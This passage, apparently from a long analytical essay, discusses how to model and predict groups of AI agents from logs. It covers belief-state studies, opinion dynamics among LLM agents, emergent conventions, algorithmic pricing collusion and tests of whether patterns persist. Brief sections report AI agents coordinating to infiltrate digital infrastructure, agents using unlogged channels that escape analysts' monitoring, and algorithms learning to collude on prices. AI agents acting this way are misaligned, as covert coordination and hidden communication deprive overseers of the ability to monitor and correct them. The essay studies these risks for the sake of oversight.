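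Ehrlich and colleagues come closest to the analyst's problem because they trained transformers on the joint output of interacting agents, though the agents were small artificial transducers, not language models. With two agents, linear maps recovered the beliefs about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Replacing the network's belief about one agent shifted its predictions about 98% of the way to the correct new predictions, but this didn't work for every process they tried.

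They then trained networks on rings of two to five agents in which each agent passed messages to the next. A full set of joint beliefs about five agents has 59,048 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each agent have only 40. Capturing 95% of the variation in the joint beliefs would take 124 dimensions, and the network used about an eleventh as many. Its description was compact because it tracked the agents separately, not because it replaced them with a group-level variable.

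Leaving an agent out can even make the description more complicated. In another experiment, the ideal observer of two agents needed 8 dimensions when it saw both agents' actions, but about 22 when it saw only one agent's. The trained networks used 16 dimensions on average in the first case and 27 in the second. An observer that sees only one agent's actions has to infer what the other probably did, which makes its beliefs about the two agents depend on each other.

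In all these studies, the researchers already knew the correct belief states for their sources. Nobody knows them for a real log, and Ehrlich and colleagues call finding beliefs without them the pivotal next step. *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (Millhouse, Petersen and Ross, 2026) extends the discussion of patterns to whether large neural networks understand anything, and ends with Rosa Cao's chapter "The Scientist in the Machine". An analyst can use a network's summaries without settling that question. By Dennett's test, the summaries only need to improve predictions of the log by enough to outweigh the length of their own description.

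### Predicting how groups change their minds

Another way to cope with limited data is to assume a simple law and estimate only a few numbers. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) used such a law from the physics of magnets. They put 32 language-model agents in a network of friendly and unfriendly ties, gave each a persona or area of expertise, and asked them all the same two-choice question. The agents then exchanged messages and answered again, for eight rounds. The researchers ran 9,600 groups across four models, 40 mathematics problems, 20 political statements and various networks.

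Two macro-variables describe each group. Net opinion is the average of the agents' opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, and conviction is the average of the squared opinions. Suppose half the agents in one group are at 1 and half at −1, while another group is split evenly between 0.2 and −0.2. Both groups have a net opinion of zero, but their convictions are 1 and 0.04. Conviction therefore distinguishes the first group, which is polarised, from the second, which is nearly indifferent. Most groups began close to indifference and moved towards consensus or polarisation.

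To predict these changes, El and colleagues reduced each agent's opinion to +1 or −1. Their rule is equivalent to

P(agent's next opinion is +1) = 1 / (1 + e^−h), with h = aF + bU + g

F is the sum of the opinions of the agent's friendly neighbours, U is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours, and g is the agent's own leaning, which the researchers estimated from its persona and the question. The 32 opinions can combine in more than four billion ways, but the rule needs only the two weights a and b and a formula for g. For all four models, a was clearly larger than b, and b was usually positive, so agents were drawn strongly towards the opinions of friendly neighbours and usually slightly towards those of unfriendly ones. This helps explain why consensus was common.

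El and colleagues tested the network rule on new questions, using a score on which always predicting no change earns 50%. The rule scored 75% to 86% when predicting the next round, while a rule that replaced each agent's neighbours with the average of the whole group scored 54% to 74%. When given only the initial opinions, the network rule scored 61% to 77% over all eight rounds, and its advantage over the group-average rule sometimes almost disappeared. For example, with Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems in new networks, the network rule scored 60.8% and the group-average rule scored 60.5%.

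The network of ties usually passes Ladyman and Ross's test, because the group average can't replace it. But the scores measure predictions of individual agents, so they don't show whether net opinion is closed. Details that help predict which agents will change sides may not help predict how many will.

The rule does better at the group level when predicting how common different outcomes are. El and colleagues sorted groups by how their majorities changed, for example whether a majority lasted, switched or broke up. When they simulated groups with the rule, the share of each type was off by an average of about three percentage points for mathematics problems and five for political statements. The rule overestimated how often individuals kept changing their minds, but these errors largely cancelled out. The rule can't reliably predict what a particular group will do, because reruns with the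 same agents, network and question often ended differently.

This is the strongest evidence here for a group-level description. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule also worked on types of network it hadn't been fitted to. A version fitted to groups of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored about 80% when predicting the next round. But the experiment made the agents easier to describe than many real ones. Their ties never changed, and in each round they saw only the latest messages, so earlier rounds could affect them only through current opinions. Describing an agent that remembered who had misled it three rounds ago would require a larger set of states.

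Results from groups of 32 or 64 may not carry over to much larger populations either. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out that in a large population, the same two agents may never meet again. If agents pair up at random, a given pair meets on average once every nine rounds in a group of ten, but once every 9,999 rounds in a group of ten thousand. A pattern of cooperation that depends on agents returning favours could disappear as the group grows. Agents in larger groups may also receive information in a different form, such as a percentage instead of a story about a named individual, and language models may respond differently to the two.

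### Rare events, hidden channels and shared errors

A description can predict a group well on average and still miss the events that matter most. In the example with ten queues, suppose the agents delete all the tasks once in 10,000 steps. Predicting every deletion perfectly would shorten a two-million-bit log of 100,000 steps by only about 150 bits, so an analyst who cared only about compression could ignore the deletions. Dennett lets the choice of description depend on how serious the errors are, which could justify keeping a variable for deletions, but only if the analyst knows they are possible. Even if an event happens in none of 200 groups, it could still happen in up to about 1.5% of such groups, at the 95% confidence level.

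Agents may also communicate through channels that the log leaves out. Their responses to each other then look like noise or coincidence. Riedl's agents had no way to send messages, and El and colleagues controlled all the messages between theirs, so neither experiment shows how well its methods would work when agents use unlogged channels. Ehrlich and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as an example of AI agents coordinating to infiltrate digital infrastructure. If such agents used an unlogged channel, an analyst who built a transducer for each agent from its recorded inputs would miss some of what the agent was responding to.

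When copies of a model share errors, the errors are harder to notice because the group looks orderly. Suppose each of eleven agents has a 30% chance of getting a question wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is wrong 30% of the time and the agents agree on every question. In El and colleagues' experiments, discussion improved the groups' answers to mathematics problems, but on political statements it moved the groups to the right with three of the four models. The researchers suggest that interaction may amplify the underlying models' biases.

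Ladyman accepts an object as real when independent kinds of data point to it. Agreement among ten copies of a model is more like ten readings from one instrument than ten independent pieces of evidence. An analyst can get more independent evidence by replacing some copies with a different model and checking whether the group still behaves the same way. However, models from different companies may have learned some of the same errors from similar training data.

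## Whether patterns last when the components adapt

A description of a group of agents fits their behavior as recorded in the log. Since then, somebody may have retrained them or replaced one with a newer model, and they may have learned from one another. Molecules in a gas don't change in these ways. Dennett, Ladyman and Crutchfield also disagree about what such changes do to a pattern. Dennett thinks selection can preserve a pattern while the parts that produce it change. Crutchfield's theorems apply only to processes whose probabilities stay the same over time. Ladyman holds that every pattern has limits, so a pattern that eventually fails may still have been real.

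### What adaptation can do to a macro-variable

In the three-state system that illustrated closure, the macro-state A consists of a1 and a2, and B consists of b alone. The system leaves A with probability 0.3 from either a1 or a2. Suppose its parts learn, and some of these probabilities change as a result.

The change may not affect the macro-rule. If a1 moved to a2 more often but still went to b with probability 0.3, the record of As and Bs would have the same statistics.

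The rule may also change slowly enough to track. Suppose the chance of leaving A rises by the same amount from a1 and a2. The letters A and B still contain everything useful, but the analyst has to keep re-estimating that chance, say from the last 400 observations. If it rises by 0.0001 with each observation, the average over those 400 is 0.02 behind the present value. If it rises ten times as fast, the average is 0.2 behind, and the analyst has to use a shorter record, which makes the estimate noisier.

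Finally, the variable itself may become less useful, or useless. Suppose only a2 changes:

| From | To a1 | To a2 | To b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| a2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The system enters A through a1 or a2 with equal probability, so its chance of leaving at the next step is 0.400. If it stays, it is more likely to be in a1, and the chance falls to 0.383, then 0.373, and so on towards 0.359. Someone who sees only the letters can therefore predict better by counting the steps since the last B. Each count gives a different prediction, so the epsilon-machine for the letters now has infinitely many states instead of two. Its statistical complexity rises from 0.985 bits to about 2.3 bits.

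All that extra memory is almost worthless, as the remaining uncertainty shows:

| What the observer knows | Uncertainty about the next letter (bits) |
|---|---|
| Only how common each letter is | 0.9997 |
| The current letter | 0.9655 |
| The current letter and the time spent in A | 0.9652 |
| Whether the system is in a1, a2 or b | 0.9504 |

Before the change, knowing the current letter saved 0.066 bits per step, and knowing the details saved nothing more. Now knowing the letter saves 0.034 bits, and knowing the details saves another 0.015. Someone who sees only the letters can't match the advantage of someone who can tell a1 from a2, however many past letters they remember.

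A pattern can disappear while closure still holds. If the chances of leaving A and of leaving B both became 0.5, whatever the detailed state, the letters would still be closed, but they would be as unpredictable as coin tosses.

### Selection and slow change

Dennett complains that philosophers have overlooked a kind of regularity that falls between that of planets, which obey physical laws, and that of people who consult rules. Selection preserves these regularities because they are principles of good design. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although no bird represents those principles. Similarly, a system that improves itself can come to follow a wise rule of thought without representing the rule anywhere inside it.

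On this view, a pattern can survive changes to its parts, because selection works through such changes. If somebody gives the chess-playing computer in the Game of Life a better program, the prediction that White will make a strong move becomes more reliable, even though almost every cell now behaves differently.

But the argument applies only to some patterns. Dennett imagines an interpreter ascribing personal quirks to someone, such as the belief that she should get her queen out early. If this loses games, a player who learns will probably stop doing it. An analyst should therefore expect an agent's pursuit of a goal to outlast its mistakes, if the goal and the circumstances stay the same.

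A difference in speed can also help a pattern last. Ladyman notes that treating two levels as separate often depends on their changing at very different rates. The cells in a muscle fibre, for example, interact much faster than the animal runs. A galaxy keeps a steady form for billions of years while stars are born and die inside it.

Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, assume that learning agents interact many times before their habits change noticeably, so each agent learns from the other's average behaviour. An analyst can then use one description for what the agents do with their present habits and another for how those habits change.

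Language-model agents only partly satisfy this assumption. Their weights stay fixed between training runs, which may be months apart, but the text they respond to changes with every message. A lesson that one agent writes into a shared file can change the group's behaviour within minutes.

### Policies, forecasts and changing probabilities

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made the best-known case against relying on past patterns. He argued that statistical relationships in economic data depend on how people respond to the policies of the time, so economists can't safely use them to predict the effects of a new policy. For example, past data may show that unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. If a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms may come to expect the higher inflation and allow for it in wages and prices, which would weaken the relationship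 the government was trying to use.

The same could happen in a group of AI agents. An analyst might notice that the queues shrink whenever a coordinator sends a reminder, and have the coordinator send one at every step. If the agents learn to ignore the reminders, the pattern disappears.

Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences, and to work out their behaviour from that. This resembles Dennett's method of ascribing goals to an agent and predicting that it will do what serves them. The remedy is only partial for AI agents, because retraining can change their goals as well as their behaviour.

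A forecast can also change what it forecasts, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. Suppose 90% of agents will use a certain server if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that share by half a point. If an analyst publishes 90%, only 45% will use the server. If the analyst then publishes 45%, the true figure is 67.5%. If the analyst keeps publishing the latest figure, the forecast and the outcome both approach 60%, where they agree.

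If each point in the forecast drives away 1.2 points of use instead, a forecast of 90% leaves the server empty, and a forecast of zero leaves it 90% full. An analyst who always publishes the latest figure will keep alternating between forecasts of 90% and zero, although a forecast of about 41% would come true.

In both cases, the relationship between the forecast and the outcome never changes. An analyst can therefore find a lasting pattern by treating the published forecast as an input to the group, as an epsilon-transducer does. The pattern fails only if the agents change how they respond to forecasts, for instance if they stop trusting an analyst who has often been wrong.

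Adaptation also causes a technical problem for epsilon-machines, because the theorems about them require a stationary process. Suppose the system leaves A with probability 0.3 in the first half of a log and 0.5 in the second half. Histories with long stays in A come mostly from the first half, so they predict further long stays. A method that splits states whenever longer histories improve prediction would find a long memory in the agents, even though they had none.

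Learning doesn't always violate stationarity. If agents keep learning in the same way forever, the whole process, including what they have learned, may have constant probabilities and need more causal states. Retraining the agents once, halfway through the log, does violate stationarity.

Ladyman's view resolves part of this case. He points out that no real system behaves the same way over unlimited time, because every system has a finite past, and the Sun's death will give everything on Earth a finite future. If real patterns had to last forever, there would be none. On this view, the link between inflation and unemployment may have been real under the old policy even if it failed under the new one.

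That doesn't help anyone who needs to know when a pattern will fail. Another theory may still apply where the first one fails, as wave optics does where ray optics fails. For agents that adapt, that theory would have to explain how they learn, and researchers have worked out parts of one for simple games.

### Two players learning rock-paper-scissors

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players who repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors. Each player gradually uses a move more often if it has done better than the player's average, and less often if it has done worse. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. In a tie, one player gains ε points and the other loses ε.

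At the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both players choose each move a third of the time. The learners don't settle there. When ε is 0, their strategies circle the equilibrium in regular orbits. When ε is 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points lead to regular orbits and others to chaos, in which tiny differences in starting point grow exponentially.

In the most chaotic case that Sato and colleagues list, small errors grow exponentially at a rate of 0.0616 per unit of time, doubling about every 11 units. Measuring the starting strategies a million times more precisely would therefore extend a forecast by only about 224 units.

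The long-run averages are much easier to predict. Every orbit, regular or chaotic, gives the players the same average score as the Nash equilibrium. Sato and Crutchfield add that, under mild conditions, the average strategy over time is the equilibrium strategy. An analyst can therefore know roughly how often a player will choose rock in the long run, but may not be able to predict how often the player will choose it next week.

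Whether the averages last depends on how the agents learn. The proof about averages assumes that the players never forget, so it doesn't apply to another set of players that Sato and Crutchfield simulated, whose memory of past rewards fades by 1% per step. Depending on the rewards for ties, these players can reach the equilibrium, repeat a cycle or remain chaotic. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a different model, in which agents with closely aligned interests become chaotic and score worse on average than they would at equilibrium.

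Sato and colleagues also give a reason why simple patterns may not last in competition. If a player learns in a regular way, an opponent who can extrapolate even crudely will exploit that regularity. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach the equilibrium or become chaotic, because neither outcome leaves a pattern to exploit. Selection then removes the regularities that would make the players predictable. Dennett's argument is therefore weaker for rivals than for agents that benefit from being predictable.

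Adaptation doesn't always destroy a pattern among human players. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) paired people at random for repeated rounds and found persistent cycles in the moves of the whole group. A model of how individuals respond explained the cycles quantitatively without any adjustable parameter. Random pairing may have helped the cycles survive, because nobody could study one opponent for long.

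Larger groups may be harder to predict. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) examined two-player games with random payoffs and found that the players' strategies settled in some games and cycled or became chaotic in others. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) extended the analysis to more players, each with many possible moves, and found that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

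Large groups of AI agents will not necessarily be chaotic, because people usually build them for a shared task, so the agents' payoffs are not random. But *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that chaos is possible with only two players and two moves each, and notes that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on. An equation that describes only one way of learning would then fail too.

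### Conventions and committed minorities

Coordination games reward predictability, so patterns have a better chance of lasting in them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play such a game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a larger group.

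With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by the fifteenth round. The least advanced model, Llama-2-70b-Chat, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The convention then outlasted the memories that had produced it. After five more interactions, an agent had no record of how the agreement began, but each new match gave it another reason to use the same letter. In this respect the convention resembles a galaxy that keeps its form while its stars are replaced.

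Groups settled on some letters more often than others, and tests of individual agents did not always show why. Llama-2 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet agents with empty memories showed no significant preference among the ten letters, but groups of these agents still favoured some letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced such biases in games with only two letters. In one test with the letters M and Q, agents repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. But their responses to longer histories were lopsided. They chose M 84.8% of the time after one pair of failures, but chose Q only 45.1% of the time after the same history with M and Q exchanged. Testing only the agents' first choices would not have revealed this bias.

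To see how stable a convention was, the researchers let a group keep agreeing until every agent remembered only successes. They then added a committed minority of agents who always used the other letter. The whole group switched only when this minority exceeded a critical size. Theoretical models predict a critical size between 10% and 40% of the group, and an experiment with people supports 25%. Overturning a letter that groups tended to favour took a larger minority than overturning its rival. Some groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

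An analyst who has only seen a group agree can't estimate the critical size of the minority needed to overturn its convention. If every agent chooses M, the log compresses to almost nothing and looks the same whether that size is small or large. The share of agents using each letter is still a good macro-variable, since it describes the group before and after a switch.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report asking each model five times whether it was playing one opponent or a whole population. The answer was always one opponent. For a game with one opponent, the models recommend sticking to the first letter that works, but if every pair in a large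 group did so, different pairs would stay on different letters. Memorisation would also not explain why the models follow a committed minority.

This is a good answer to the charge that the models followed a script, but it doesn't settle whether training taught them the more general habits the convention depends on, such as repeating whatever worked last time. That question matters more to an analyst, because a new model may have different habits. The four models already differed in which letters they favoured. The agents in these experiments adapted only through their short memories, so the results don't show what retraining would do to a convention.

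### Pricing algorithms with new partners

A newcomer can learn a convention from a few interactions with anybody in the group. Experiments with pricing algorithms show that patterns are more fragile when they depend on one partner's habits.

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being instructed to. Calvano and colleagues demonstrated it in simulations in 2020. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn rebuilt that setting with two sellers, each choosing among 20 prices. Each seller's algorithm receives both prices from the previous round. For each of the 400 possible pairs, it keeps a running estimate of the profit from every price it could charge next. It chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate.

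They measured collusion with the index

M = (average profit − competitive profit) / (highest joint profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would at the Nash equilibrium, and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of both firms could. After training together, the sellers scored between 0.70 and 0.87. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other's response made the cut unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

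Eschenbaum and colleagues then stopped the learning and paired sellers from separate training runs. The runs had the same costs and demand and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The index fell to about zero and stayed there. When the new partner also had different costs, the index fell by 72% on average. If the sellers could keep learning, they eventually restored fairly high profits, but this took so long that the researchers doubt firms could wait for it. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average.

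Collusion broke down because each seller had learned how its partner responded to price cuts. Two pairs could settle on the same high price even though their sellers responded to cuts quite differently. "Both sellers charge a high price" accurately described each pair but left out what kept the price high. The problem would not have shown up in a log of either pair after training, because the prices usually stopped changing altogether. Further detail could not have improved predictions of constant prices, so the description would have passed a test for closure.

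In some settings, high prices lasted with new partners when each algorithm could see only its own previous price. Eschenbaum and colleagues explain that this restriction forces the algorithms to learn simpler strategies that depend less on their training partners. But part of the result follows from the design, because once learning stops, a seller that can't see its partner's price will charge the same prices whoever the partner is. It also can't respond when a partner undercuts it, so a partner that was still learning might take advantage of it.

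It is uncertain how far these findings apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how big a threat self-learning algorithms pose. Eschenbaum and colleagues think the greater danger is that firms will coordinate the design of their algorithms. Rivals that bought the same ready-trained algorithm might also avoid the problem of unfamiliar partners.

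Language models might restore high prices with a new partner much faster than these sellers do, because they can draw on general knowledge rather than only a table of profits. But they might also respond to changes in wording that would have no effect on a pricing table, much as different prompts changed which groups Riedl could predict.

### Tests of persistence

To find out whether a description will last, an analyst has to change the group and see what happens. The simplest change is to replace an agent, either with a different model or with a copy that has learned alongside other partners. The analyst first scores the old description on the new logs without adjusting it, then refits it and scores it again on logs that weren't used for the fit:

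| Result on the new logs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The old description predicts as well as before | The macro-rule has survived |
| It predicts worse, but refitting restores its accuracy | The rule has changed, but the variable still works |
| Refitting doesn't help, but another variable or more detail does | The variable no longer captures what matters |
| Nothing the analyst tries helps | The group may have become less predictable |

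Replacing a single agent isn't enough to test whether a pattern lasts, because a minority just below the critical size may have little lasting effect on a convention, while a slightly larger one overturns it. The analyst should replace two agents, then three, and so on, and repeat the series with different agents in case the pattern depends on one of them. Retraining is a separate test, because it may change every copy of a model at once.

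To test whether forecasts affect the group, the analyst can publish the forecast in a random half of the runs and keep it private in the rest. With 200 runs of each kind, a difference of about ten percentage points in how often an outcome occurs would be unlikely to arise by chance. The analyst should also publish some forecasts that are deliberately too high or too low. The results show how strongly the group responds, and therefore whether repeated refitting will settle on a correct forecast or swing back and forth.

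Re-estimating the description at regular intervals reveals slower changes. If the estimates keep moving in one direction, the rule is drifting, and the analyst can compare the speed of the drift with the time needed to collect enough data. In one long log, drift can look like long memory, but the two are easier to tell apart with several groups that start at different times. If all the groups change on the same date, a software update is a likely cause, but if they change after the same number of steps, the agents are probably learning.

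These tests cover only the changes that someone thought to try. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) warns that simulations can reveal very little about how a pricing algorithm will respond to inputs it first receives in use. The analyst can keep running the tests after deployment, and should record the models, prompts and partners for which each description has held, so that anyone who relies on a description can see when the group has changed beyond those tested conditions.
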